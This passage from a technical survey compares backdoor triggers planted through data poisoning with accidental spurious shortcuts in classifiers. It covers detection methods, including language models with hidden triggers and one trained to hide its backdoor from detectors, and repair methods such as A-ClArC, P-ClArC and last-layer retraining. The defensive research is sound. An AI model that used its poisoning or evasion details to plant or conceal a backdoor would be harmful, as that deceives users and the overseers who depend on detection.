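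On language models, the test separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUC of at least 0.98 in every setting. Four other detectors, which examine the model's internal activity, did worst on a model that gave a hostile reply only if the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The best of the four reached an AUC of 0.761 there, while the test reached 0.982. On another model, which the researchers had trained specifically to hide its backdoor from detectors of that kind, the test reached 1.000 and the best of the four reached 0.910.

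But a low score isn't specific to backdoors. Keenan and colleagues found that images from an unrelated dataset and images altered to fool the network also formed groups of their own. The main experiments don't include natural shortcuts, but a blue 3 that a network classifies as zero because of its colour should also get a low score against trusted white digits, whether the network learned the colour from correctly labelled zeros or from relabelled ones. If the trusted set came from the same archive as the training data, it might contain blue zeros itself, which could explain the network's answer and keep the score from being low. Keenan and colleagues do require trusted examples on which the model uses normal mechanisms and gives normal answers, but this is hard to guarantee for an artifact that nobody has noticed.

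### False alarms from natural shortcuts

If natural shortcuts can behave like triggers, they should also set off trigger detectors. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of this, found in a study of why one detector makes mistakes. The detector multiplies an image's pixel values by factors from 2 to 12, capping them at the maximum, and counts how often the network's answer stays the same. Ordinary images should soon become unrecognisable, whereas a strong trigger should keep producing the attacker's label.

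Some clean images also kept their label after brightening, usually because the main object was dark enough to stay visible. In one picture of a cat, though, only a scattered pattern of pixels remained, and it seemed to be enough for the network to classify the image as a cat. The researchers stamped this pattern onto a black image, a noisy image and another photograph, and they interpret the result as a spurious correlation. They say this observation explains some high scores, but stress that it isn't a systematic way to find spurious features.

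The case is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show how often this happens. On CIFAR-10, the original detector flagged about 18% of clean images across seven attacks, and nobody knows how many of those images involved shortcuts. Pal and colleagues' improved detector, which first finds the part of the image that carries the trigger, flagged between 10% and 16% of clean images and caught far more of the poisoned images than the original did.

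*BaDExpert* (2023) measures this more directly. Its method trains a suspect model further on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels, which removes much of the model's normal ability but leaves the backdoor. Comparing the retrained model with the original then exposes triggered inputs. The researchers also constructed triggers for networks trained only on clean data, and these worked on more than 99% of images. The detector separated inputs with these natural triggers from ordinary ones with an AUC of about 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on a set of traffic signs, compared with an average of 0.99 for planted triggers.

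A detector that flags both backdoor triggers and spurious correlations is useful for blocking manipulated inputs, but it fails as a test of whether a supplier tampered with a model, because it can flag a clean one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) names this as a primary concern and presents the hypothesis that detectors give more false positives on clean models with more natural vulnerabilities, such as correlations learned from biased samples.

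How much such false alarms matter depends on how common backdoors and natural shortcuts are. If one of 100 models has a backdoor and 50 have a natural shortcut, a detector that flags 99% of backdoors and 20% of shortcuts would flag about eleven models, ten of which have no backdoor. Liu and colleagues' method for recognising natural triggers reduced this problem and raised overall detection accuracy by 17% to 41%, but it would probably still report a copyright tag as planted.

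### Cases that the data cannot settle

Two pairs of cases remain hard to tell apart even after every check on the data. One is a clean-label trigger and a natural artifact that appears in only one class. Whether a scanner or an attacker tints the same zeros blue, the files can be identical. In both cases the labels look right, the tint has the same effect on other digits, and trusted data contain no blue zeros. Distorted images or an unusual mark may give an attack away, but an attacker can avoid these by accepting a somewhat weaker attack.

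The other pair involves false labels. Suppose a scanner tints a batch of digits blue, and the labeling program can't read blue images and writes "zero" whenever it fails. If the batch contains 20 of each digit from 1 to 9, the resulting files are identical to those in the backdoor set. All 180 labels are wrong, and the network learns to answer "zero" for blue images, though no attacker was involved. Someone who notices that the labels don't match the images has good reason to suspect tampering, but still needs to ask how the labels were made.

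In both pairs, the checks on the data show whether the labels need correcting and whether an outsider could exploit the feature. But the engineer needs records to decide whether to distrust the supplier's other data.

### A fair test of the checks

No experiment here included all four checks on the same set of accidental and planted features. Anders and colleagues' patched photographs differed in the number of marked images and in their labels. Gautam and colleagues came closer, with the square on 20% of stop signs in one dataset and 15% in another, but they tested how well a method finds marked images, not whether anyone could tell which kind they were.

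A better experiment would build many datasets from the same images and give them to people who don't know how each was made. Some would have a correctly labelled one-class artifact, some a dirty-label trigger, some a clean-label trigger with or without distortion, and some a systematic labelling fault. Others would contain only a natural correlation or nothing unusual at all. Within each comparison, the feature, the number of marked images and the class sizes should match across the datasets. Between comparisons, the number of marked images should vary from a handful to thousands. Each setting would also need several networks, since networks trained on similar artifacts can depend on them to very different degrees.

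The testers should report which kind each feature is, or answer "cannot tell". A single detection rate would hide important errors, such as calling a scanner fault an attack. The collection should also include identical pairs, like the two versions of the blue zeros. Nobody can do better than guess on those without records of origin, so a method that seems to succeed must be using some accidental difference in how the researchers built the datasets. Adding the records in a second round would show how much they help.

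Some of the attacks should come from people who have read the checks and tried to pass them. The images should include photographs as well as digits, because a false label is much harder to spot on a picture of a skin lesion than on a digit.

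## Whether a repair for one works on the other

If a backdoor trigger is only another spurious feature, a repair that stops a network from using one should also work on the other. But researchers measure success differently for the two. Those who repair shortcuts want the right answer on inputs that contain the spurious feature, while those who remove backdoors often count any answer other than the attacker's as a success.

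### Deleting the marked images

The simplest repair is to find the marked images, delete them and train a new network on the rest. This would leave the one-class set with 820 white zeros and 1,000 of every other digit, and the backdoor set with 1,000 white zeros and 980 of every other digit. Every remaining label in both sets would be right, and there would be no blue images from which a network could learn anything about blue.

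Deletion removes almost a fifth of the genuine zeros from the one-class set. Anders and colleagues warn that losing data this way does the most harm when data are scarce, and that retraining a large model can be very expensive. The network loses much less when images are deleted from the backdoor set, because those images had false labels.

Deletion also has to be more thorough for a backdoor than for a spurious correlation. In the earlier linear model, a few leftover images can change an average answer only if their labels are false, as a backdoor's can be.

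Experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues offer some evidence that one repair can work on both backdoors and spurious correlations. They deleted the images that their detector ranked highest and retrained the model. This stopped the dirty-label attacks and also the plain clean-label attacks, whose data look like an artifact found in only one class.

### Spreading the artifact over every class

Anders and colleagues keep the marked images and add the artifact to the other classes until it no longer predicts anything. They call this augmentative class artifact compensation, or A-ClArC. It has four steps:

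1. Record which images in the affected class carry the artifact.
2. Build an artifact model $h$, a function that adds the artifact to an input.
3. Apply $h$ to a random share of the images in every class, without changing their labels.
4. Continue training the existing network on the result.

For a watermark, the artifact model pastes pixels:

$$h(x) = (1-\alpha)\odot x + \alpha\odot z.$$

Here $z$ contains the watermark's pixel values, $\alpha$ is its opacity at each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Other artifacts look different in every picture, such as the mannequin heads that often appear with the ImageNet class "stole". For these, the repair works on the activity $a$ inside one of the network's layers. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the activity of marked and unmarked images from the same class, and the direction $v$, of length 1, at right angles to its boundary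 represents the artifact. The artifact model is then

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z_+,$$

where $z_+$ is the average activity of the marked images. This replaces the part of $a$ that lies along $v$ with the value typical of marked images and leaves the rest alone. Only the later layers continue training, since changes to the earlier ones could move the artifact to a different direction.

Anders and colleagues started with networks that had each been trained with some images of one digit coloured. When every test digit was coloured, some of these networks read only 10% correctly. After further training with 20% of the images in every class coloured, all of them did almost as well on coloured digits as on the ordinary test set.

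The results on ImageNet were more uneven. When the researchers added a jigsaw-puzzle pattern to every test image, accuracy fell sharply for a network that had continued training on unaltered images, while the repaired network recovered to about 50%. The repair made little difference for a watermark on garbage trucks, but the watermark had hardly affected the predictions before the repair.

### The same repair on the two sets of blue digits

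Suppose the engineer colours 200 correctly labelled images of each digit from 1 to 9 blue in both sets. Each set now has 1,980 blue images, and the share of them labelled zero falls from 100% to about 9%.

The earlier logistic model, with shape worth $+4$ for a clear zero and $-4$ for any other clear digit, can estimate the colour weight $w$ that a network learns from this. In the backdoor set, all blue images have the shape of another digit and 180 of the 1,980 have the label zero, so $w$ settles where

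$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-4)}} = \frac{180}{1980},$$

which gives $w \approx 1.7$. In the one-class set, the shapes already explain the 180 blue zeros, so they pull on the weight only weakly and it ends up slightly negative.

| After colouring 200 images of each other digit | One-class set | Backdoor set |
|---|---|---|
| Blue images labelled zero | 180 of 1,980 | 180 of 1,980 |
| Blue images with a false label | 0 | 180 |
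| Colour weight | −1.2 | 1.7 |
| Probability of "zero" for a clear blue 3 | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Fewest correct blue images of other digits that would keep a blue 3 from becoming a zero | 1 | 181 |

The repair works on both sets in this model, but they need different amounts of it. One counterexample is enough when the labels are right, while the backdoor set needs more correctly labelled blue images than mislabelled ones. Real networks probably need more than one counterexample in the one-class set too, since they can learn colour before shape.

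The repaired backdoor set still contains 180 false labels, which a large network could memorise. It would be better to correct them first. The 180 images would then be counterexamples to the colour rule, and the engineer might not need to colour any others. The one-class set has no false labels to correct.

### Projecting the artifact out of the network

The other repair by Anders and colleagues needs no further training. Projective class artifact compensation, or P-ClArC, inserts a fixed step into the network that removes the artifact from every input:

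$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z_-.$$

The only difference from the previous formula is that $z_-$ is the average activity of the unmarked images. A blue zero therefore gets the colour value of a typical white zero, and a white zero should barely change.

The repaired networks did better than the originals on coloured test digits, though still somewhat worse than on white ones. As a control, the researchers projected out a random direction, which badly damaged the networks. They suggest the results varied because they estimated $v$ from a single class, and it may not fit the others.

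The method assumes that the artifact's direction is at right angles to everything else the network needs. Comparing marked and unmarked images from the same class is meant to ensure this, because blue zeros and white zeros differ only in colour. But in the backdoor set, the blue images labelled zero are really other digits, so a classifier that separates them from white zeros could use shape as well as colour. Projecting out the direction it finds could damage the network's ability to recognise zeros. To avoid this, the engineer would need to compare the same digits with and without blue, which requires knowing the trigger and being able to add it.

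Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, tested projection on backdoors with exactly this advantage. Yu trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, using four kinds of trigger and three training runs for each. The repair had 5,000 pairs of training images with and without the trigger. Yu computed the difference in activity for each pair, found the directions that best accounted for these differences, and removed them just before the final layer. Even with the best of many settings, projection stopped only one of the triggers:

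| Trigger | Attack success after projection | Target class's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 13.9% | −0.67 |
| Slight warping of the image | 68.3% | +0.11 |
| Faint overlaid pattern | 88.8% | +0.44 |
| Faint wave pattern | 94.1% | +0.75 |

The last column follows from a simple condition. Let $m$ be the target class's lead over the best other class before the repair, $\delta_t$ the amount by which projection lowers the target's score, and $\delta_o$ the amount by which it raises the best other score. The answer changes only if

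$$m - (\delta_t + \delta_o) < 0.$$

Yu found that the direction removed was almost parallel to the one the final layer uses to recognise the target class (a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97), so a stronger edit would also make the model worse at recognising genuine members of that class. If the trigger had only shifted every image along one direction, removing that direction should have restored most of the original answers, because the edit barely reduced accuracy on clean images. The three triggers that persisted after the edit must therefore have changed the activity in other ways too.

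Shortcuts may not behave differently. Any feature that strongly predicts a class may line up with that class by the final layer, whether or not the examples containing it are labelled correctly. P-ClArC can also act earlier in the network, and Anders and colleagues found that colour was easiest to isolate at the input. Yu's result is evidence against projection at the end of a network, but it doesn't show how well an earlier projection would work.

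Yu's own repair doesn't use the direction. It flags inputs whose activity is unusually far from that of clean images and moves them to the average activity of the classes other than the target. This lowered attack success from 99.5% to 7.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.4% to 89.2%. In the reported setting, the repair moves every flagged input to the same point, so a triggered frog is no longer classified as an aeroplane but may not be classified as a frog either. This repair would be wrong for a one-class artifact, because a flagged blue zero really is a zero and the reset would push it into another class.

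### Other inputs that still work

Another known way to remove a backdoor is to add the trigger to images from every class and keep their labels correct. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* on three image datasets and two kinds of network. They continued training each backdoored network on correctly labeled images that had the trigger, much as A-ClArC does with an artifact. The trigger's success rate fell close to chance and accuracy on clean images mostly held up, except when the trigger differed from image to image.

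They then looked for other inputs that might activate the same backdoor. They averaged the difference in activity between triggered and clean images to get a direction $d$, and adjusted each test image $x$ step by step to increase

$$J(x) = -\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y_t\big) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle,$$

where $y_t$ is the target class, $\varphi(x)$ the activity inside the network and $\beta$ the weight given to the direction. No pixel could change by more than an eighth of the brightness range. These altered images often still reached the target class after the repair. The same happened with two published defences on CIFAR-10. After one of them, the original trigger worked 8% to 21% of the time and the altered images 74% to 87%. After the other, the figures were 7% to 10% and 63% to 85%.

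Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences remove the trigger but leave the backdoor. Another explanation is that small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any ordinary classifier, with or without a backdoor. Their main results don't include the same search on a network that never had a backdoor. The direction $d$ doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If Yu is right that trigger directions nearly coincide with the target class's own direction, any image altered to resemble that class would move along $d$.

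If the conclusion holds, it matters more for backdoors than for accidental shortcuts, because an attacker might look for a replacement trigger. But this search needs access to the network and a separate calculation for each image. The A-ClArC experiments on digits don't show whether such inputs remained, because Anders and colleagues tested the repaired networks only with the colour they had spread over the classes.

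### Retraining only the last layer

Another repair rests on the idea that a network can learn the core feature but give it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the background always matched the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst group of test images was 38.4% but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network had learned to recognise the birds.

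They found the same with coloured digits. In some cases the network got every image in the worst group wrong, yet a simple linear classifier could read the digits from its internal activity almost as well as possible. The repair, which they call deep feature reweighting, freezes everything except the last layer's weights $W$ and fits those again on a small set $B$ in which every combination of class and spurious feature is equally common:

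$$W^* = \arg\min_W \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\mathcal{L}\big(W\varphi(x),\,y\big).$$

Neither of the sets with 180 blue images contains the examples that $B$ needs. To create them, the engineer would have to colour some digits, and in the backdoor set would also need labels that don't come from the poisoned images. The repair can succeed only if the last layer still receives information about the digit's shape when the digit is blue. Yu's stubborn triggers raise doubts about this for some backdoors, because much of the information about the original image may be lost before the last layer.

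Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared last-layer retraining with four other repairs for shortcuts under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only eight in each of the rare groups that broke the correlation. Each task had two classes and one misleading feature. The repairs all started from the same trained network:

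- **Group DRO** continues training while giving more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.
- **RR-ClArC** continues training with a penalty on sensitivity to the artifact's direction $v$.
- **CFKD** alters images until the network changes its answer, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed, and adds the images where it hasn't to the training data with their original labels.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and misleading feature for five of the nine datasets.

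| Task and misleading feature | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
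| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets, but it did not improve results on the cancer images in the table. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because in most cases it had only 32 images to learn from, and the network usually classified those perfectly already. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 372. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images the original network was not trained on, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare.

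The choice of settings was also close to random, because the validation data contained only two images from each rare group. So even among accidental shortcuts, the best repair depends on the feature and the data. If a repair worked on blue zeros but failed on a blue trigger, that alone would not show that the two are different kinds of problem.

### Rare exceptions can be valuable or harmful

Several repairs for shortcuts give extra weight to examples that are hard for the network. If most waterbirds appear on water, the few on land are hard for a network that relies on the background, and it needs to learn from them. In a dirty-label attack, the hard examples may be the poisoned ones, so these repairs could give extra weight to the poison.

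If the engineer groups the backdoor set by colour and training label, then applies Group DRO, one group will consist of the 180 blue images falsely labelled zero. If the network hasn't fitted this group yet, its loss will be high, and the repair will push the network harder towards learning that blue means zero. Last-layer retraining would have the same problem if the blue zeros in its balanced set came from these images.

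Delzer and Bender also describe Just Train Twice, a method that trains a weak network first, then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. On the backdoor set, a weak network that can read shapes but hasn't learned the trigger would get the 180 false labels wrong, so the second round of training would give them extra weight. A defender against backdoors would want to discard them instead. This conflict doesn't arise if the blue images have true labels, so the engineer should check the labels before choosing a repair.

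### What each repair needs to know

The owner of a dataset with an accidental artifact usually has the images that contain it, even if nobody has noticed it, but a customer who buys a backdoored network may have neither the poisoned data nor the trigger. Anders and colleagues point out that triggers are usually absent from the data still available after training.

| Repair | What it needs | One-class artifact | Dirty-label trigger |
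|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and retrain | A list of the marked images and the rest of the training data | Available after a successful search | The list must be nearly complete |
| A-ClArC | Marked and unmarked images, or a copy of the artifact | Available after a successful search | Also needs correct labels, and a reconstructed trigger if the poisoned data are missing |
| P-ClArC | Marked and unmarked images that differ only in the artifact | Both occur within the class | Needs the same images with and without the trigger |
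| Last-layer retraining | A small set balanced across classes and the artifact | The engineer must add the artifact to other classes | Also needs trusted labels and a known trigger |
| CFKD | A teacher and a program that generates realistic altered images | No group labels needed | Untested by Delzer and Bender |
| Yu's reset | Clean images and the target class | Would misclassify marked members of the class | No trigger needed once the settings are fixed |

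Reliable group labels can be hard to get even without an attacker. Delzer and Bender tried to infer them by using SpRAy to cluster heatmaps. This worked well for background brightness but produced no usable groups for gender, and in one of the watermark datasets only 20% of the images it placed in a rare group belonged there. CFKD avoids this problem because the teacher judges each altered image directly. In principle, CFKD could expose an unknown trigger if an altered image happened to contain it, but Delzer and Bender's experiments used only two classes and no planted triggers.

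### What would settle the question

Deletion followed by retraining has the most direct evidence on both kinds of data, because Khaddaj and colleagues tested it on both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. Researchers have mostly tested the other repairs on only one kind. Anders and colleagues applied A-ClArC and P-ClArC to correctly labelled artifacts, and Yu and Abad and colleagues applied similar edits to triggers with false labels. Yang and colleagues tested weight decay and input noise on correctly labelled patterns. These studies used different features, networks and measures, so comparing their numbers can't show whether a repair fails on triggers because they are triggers.

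A direct comparison would apply every repair to networks trained on the one-class and backdoor sets, with the same blue, the same 180 images and several random starting points. The networks should also be matched on how strongly blue affects their predictions before the repair. Otherwise a repair could look worse on backdoors only because the trigger started out stronger. Varying the number of marked images in each set would produce networks with overlapping ranges of strength, which would make this matching possible.

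Researchers should test each repair twice, first with only what an engineer could realistically know, then with the exact artifact and all the true labels. If a gap between the repair's results on spurious correlations and on backdoors closed in the second test, the difference would come from the information available, not from what the networks had learned. If a gap remained when the correlation and the trigger were equally strong, that would count against the view that a trigger is only another feature.

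The test should measure accuracy on blue digits against their true labels, separately for zeros and for the other digits. A repair that makes a network label every blue 3 as a 7 would score well on attack success alone, and an average over all digits could hide a loss of accuracy on real zeros. The test should then search for other inputs that the networks label as zero, with the same limit on pixel changes for every network. This search should include networks trained only on white digits, to show how easily an ordinary classifier can be fooled in the same way.
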